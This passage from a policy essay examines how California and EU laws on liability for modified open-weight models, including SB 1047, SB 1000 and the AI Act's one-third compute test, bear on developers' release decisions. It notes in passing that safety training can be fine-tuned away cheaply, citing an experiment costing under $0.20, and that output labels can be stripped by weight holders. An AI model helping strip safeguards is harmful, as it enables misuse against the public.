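In June 2024, Meta's Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener replied that the bill did not cover startups or ban open sourcing. Others predicted that developers would stop publishing weights. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that Meta couldn't prevent people from fine-tuning away a model's refusals, so the only safe way to comply might be to withhold the weights. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren called withholding weights developers' "natural response" to liability for downstream misuse. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote the next day that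 the bill needed improvement to avoid harming the open-source community.

Sunny Gandhi, vice president of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, responded to the critics in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi pointed out that developers would have to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which answers a common criticism, made by Lofgren among others, that they would need a "kill switch" for everyone's copies. Gandhi also pointed out that responsibility would move to a modifier who spent more than $10 million, but this does little to answer the concern about stripping, which costs far less.

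Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop a release. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that a developer deterred by the bill ought to be deterred. That is reasonable if the model could really help someone kill thousands of people. The objection that the bill would discourage releases is stronger for a model that would help defenders more than attackers, because the developer would face a lawsuit over the attacks without being paid for the defense.

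The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. EPIC, a privacy organization, describes SB 53 as a pared-down version that requires the largest developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. SB 1047's duty to prevent harm from derivatives never took effect, so it can't be why Meta withheld Muse Spark in April 2026.

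The veto also left the critics' prediction untested. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, so the dispute was about models that Meta had yet to build. A company can sway lawmakers by predicting its own withdrawal, and it risks little by doing so. It never has to follow through if the bill fails, and it can comply and credit the amendments if the bill passes. Lofgren's statement is even weaker evidence about Meta, since she was predicting what other people would do.

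### Europe's one-third test

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A company usually becomes the provider by developing a model and offering it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) clarified when a company that modifies a model also becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the modifier only has to document its own changes and new training data.

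Removing a model's safety training takes far less computing power than this threshold. If the computing power for the original training run cost $100 million, a modifier would reach the threshold after spending about $33 million at the same prices. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment that undid a model's safety training for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's paid service. Even $50 would be only about 1/670,000 of the amount that triggers the provider's duties. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous changes are among the cheapest.

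The EU's test does apply to a few commercial modifiers. Cursor says its own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as the original Kimi model's training. That is about nine times the EU's threshold, so Cursor would apparently count as a provider if it offered Composer 2 in the EU. California's SB 1047 had a similar limit on fine-tuning for the smallest models it covered, at 30% of the original computing power. But that limit was a fixed number of operations, so it would have been only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much computing power.

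The one-third test determines who must do the paperwork and manage risks under the AI Act, but not who compensates an injured person. If a modification is too small to make the modifier a provider, the original developer doesn't automatically become the provider of the modified model. Compared with SB 1047, the European rules therefore give a developer less reason to fear what modifiers will do, even though most modifiers don't become providers.

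The Act also rewards some open releases. Providers of models under a free and open-source license don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or downstream companies, and foreign providers of these models don't need a representative in the EU. All of these providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemptions don't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of the most capable open models therefore benefit little from these exemptions.

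Smaller developers may lose the exemption if they try to earn money from hosts. The trade publication PPC Land reports that requiring payment for commercial use counts as monetization under the guidelines, which disqualifies the model. A developer with a small model therefore has to weigh fees from hosts against the work of additional documentation. The loss probably doesn't matter for a large model such as Kimi K3, because models above the systemic-risk threshold don't qualify anyway.

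The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it set August 2, 2026 as the date to start enforcing the duties with fines. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

DeepSeek published its new V4-Pro weights 11 days after the fines became available, under an MIT license with no territorial limits. The prospect of fines evidently didn't deter it from releasing the weights to Europeans. But DeepSeek may have considered a European fine unlikely, so the release is weak evidence of how it would respond to a larger or more certain liability.

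### Compensation for damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is more relevant to injured people, treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer pay for damage from a defect without proof of negligence. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be treated as its manufacturer. Gomes accordingly lists companies that deploy modified models among those liable for the removal of safeguards.

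The directive could cover modifiers that the AI Act does not, since a modification that takes little work can make a product much more dangerous. A company that strips a model's safeguards and sells it to the public might be liable even if the work took an afternoon. The original developer could still be liable for a defect in what it supplied, and courts might have to decide whether easily removable safeguards count as one. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would help a volunteer group more than a company that publishes weights to win customers.

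The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so its effect on releases is still unknown. Gomes notes that liability gives commercial companies an incentive but does little about misuse by people who aren't running a business. If someone uses a pseudonym to post a model stripped of its safeguards, the victim may have nobody to sue except the developer.

### California's rule for modified image generators

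In 2026 California gave developers a specific duty concerning those who modify their models. The law, SB 1000, passed on September 30 and took effect immediately (CalMatters, 2026). It requires developers of systems that generate images, video or audio to put a hidden label in the output showing where it came from. It has no minimum number of users, whereas the previous version covered only systems with more than a million a month.

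If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee, which must then fix the system or stop using it and report back within 96 hours. If the licensee doesn't, the developer must tell the state's attorney general. Violations cost $5,000 a day.

An earlier draft required the developer to end the license. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licenses are irrevocable. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that permissive licenses allow distributors to add terms, and that some other open-source licenses already end when a user breaks them. Kühn may be right about the law, but a developer that added such a term would no longer be offering the model on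 the usual MIT conditions. Legislators removed most of the conflict by allowing a notice instead.

The final rule doesn't require developers to monitor those who modify their models. Since the duty begins only when the developer knows about a violation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. An attribution clause or a hosting fee creates the opposite incentive, because a developer can enforce either only by finding out who uses its model.

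Open-weight developers may find the labeling requirement itself harder to meet. The label must be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent that this is technically feasible, but someone with the weights and code can often remove the step that adds it. The requirement will have little effect on releases if courts accept that nothing better is feasible, but otherwise a developer might have to keep its image model closed.

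### Models kept out of some countries

A developer can respond to a law by excluding the place where it applies from the model's license. The developer loses users by doing this, so an exclusion is better evidence that the law affects release decisions than a warning about what the developer might do. People there can still download the weights, but the license may protect the developer. According to PPC Land, a developer remains responsible for its model when another company builds it into a product for the EU market, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution there.

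In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. That September, its terms for Llama 3.2 withheld rights to the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built on the models. Lofgren attributed Meta's decision to Europe's "precautionary rules" and cited it as evidence that California might lose models too.

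Liability for modification is an unlikely reason for the exclusion, because Meta released Llama 3.1 405B that same July without excluding Europeans. This text model was trained with almost four times the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and people could strip its safeguards as easily as those of a multimodal model. If Meta had feared responsibility for derivatives, it would have had more reason to restrict this model. Data protection law is a more likely reason, since Irish regulators had asked Meta that June to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts.

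Huxiu reports that in August 2026 MiniMax excluded the United States, the EU, the UK and South Korea from the license for its H3 video model. MiniMax's Ryan Lee attributed the American exclusion to copyright lawsuits by Hollywood studios over generated video. The company said it excluded the other places because regulation there was still changing. Organizations there can request separate permission if they promise to take compliance measures.

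Neither reason concerns who is responsible for a modified model. The studios' complaint would apply to a film character generated by an unmodified H3, and uncertainty about regulation would also affect a closed service. Open weights may still make the copyright problem worse, because a modifier can remove any filter that comes with them, whereas a developer that runs its own service can block a character after a studio complains. But MiniMax didn't give this as a reason, and the exclusions alone can't show that it mattered.

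The option of separate permission suggests that MiniMax wanted to know who its customers in these places were and what they had promised. It could then publish the weights elsewhere without giving up all its business in these places. Moonshot treats large hosts similarly, but its added condition is a share of revenue instead of legal compliance.

### Using a change in law as a test

A new law can be a better test of developers' incentives than a new derivative model, because the law isn't a result of the developer's popularity. It also takes effect on a known date and often applies to only some places or models. MiniMax published the same model at the same time under different conditions in different countries. That difference must come from something about the countries, not from the model's quality, its training cost or the company's need for money.

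But that comparison reflects every difference between the countries, including lawsuits, regulation and the value of each market. To isolate the effect of assigning responsibility for modified models, researchers would need a law that changed who is responsible for derivatives and little else. Published game-theoretic models of regulation, such as the one by Qiu and colleagues, can change one rule at a time, but legislators usually change several. SB 1047 would have introduced audits and shutdown requirements along with its rules on derivatives. If it had become law and Meta had then stopped publishing large models, researchers would have had trouble telling which requirement was the cause.

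They would also have to look for responses other than withdrawal. A developer could have avoided SB 1047 by training a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations. A count of open releases would not have shown that the law affected what the developer built. Developers can also act before a law takes effect, so a comparison that starts on the effective date could miss the response.

SB 1000 offers a narrower test because it applies to image, video and audio generators but not to text-only models. Researchers could compare how openly the same developers release both kinds of model before and after September 2026. If developers began withholding image generators but kept publishing text models, the new duties would be a plausible cause. But the duty to act against modifiers arrived together with wider labeling requirements, so researchers would still need to check whether developers that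 already labeled their output changed their releases too.

A company might keep a model out of Europe for a few months as a bargaining tactic, then release it there once regulators make concessions. Researchers can learn more from what the developer does after the rule changes. If it returns when legislators remove its responsibility for derivatives but leave the rest of the law in place, that responsibility probably kept it away.
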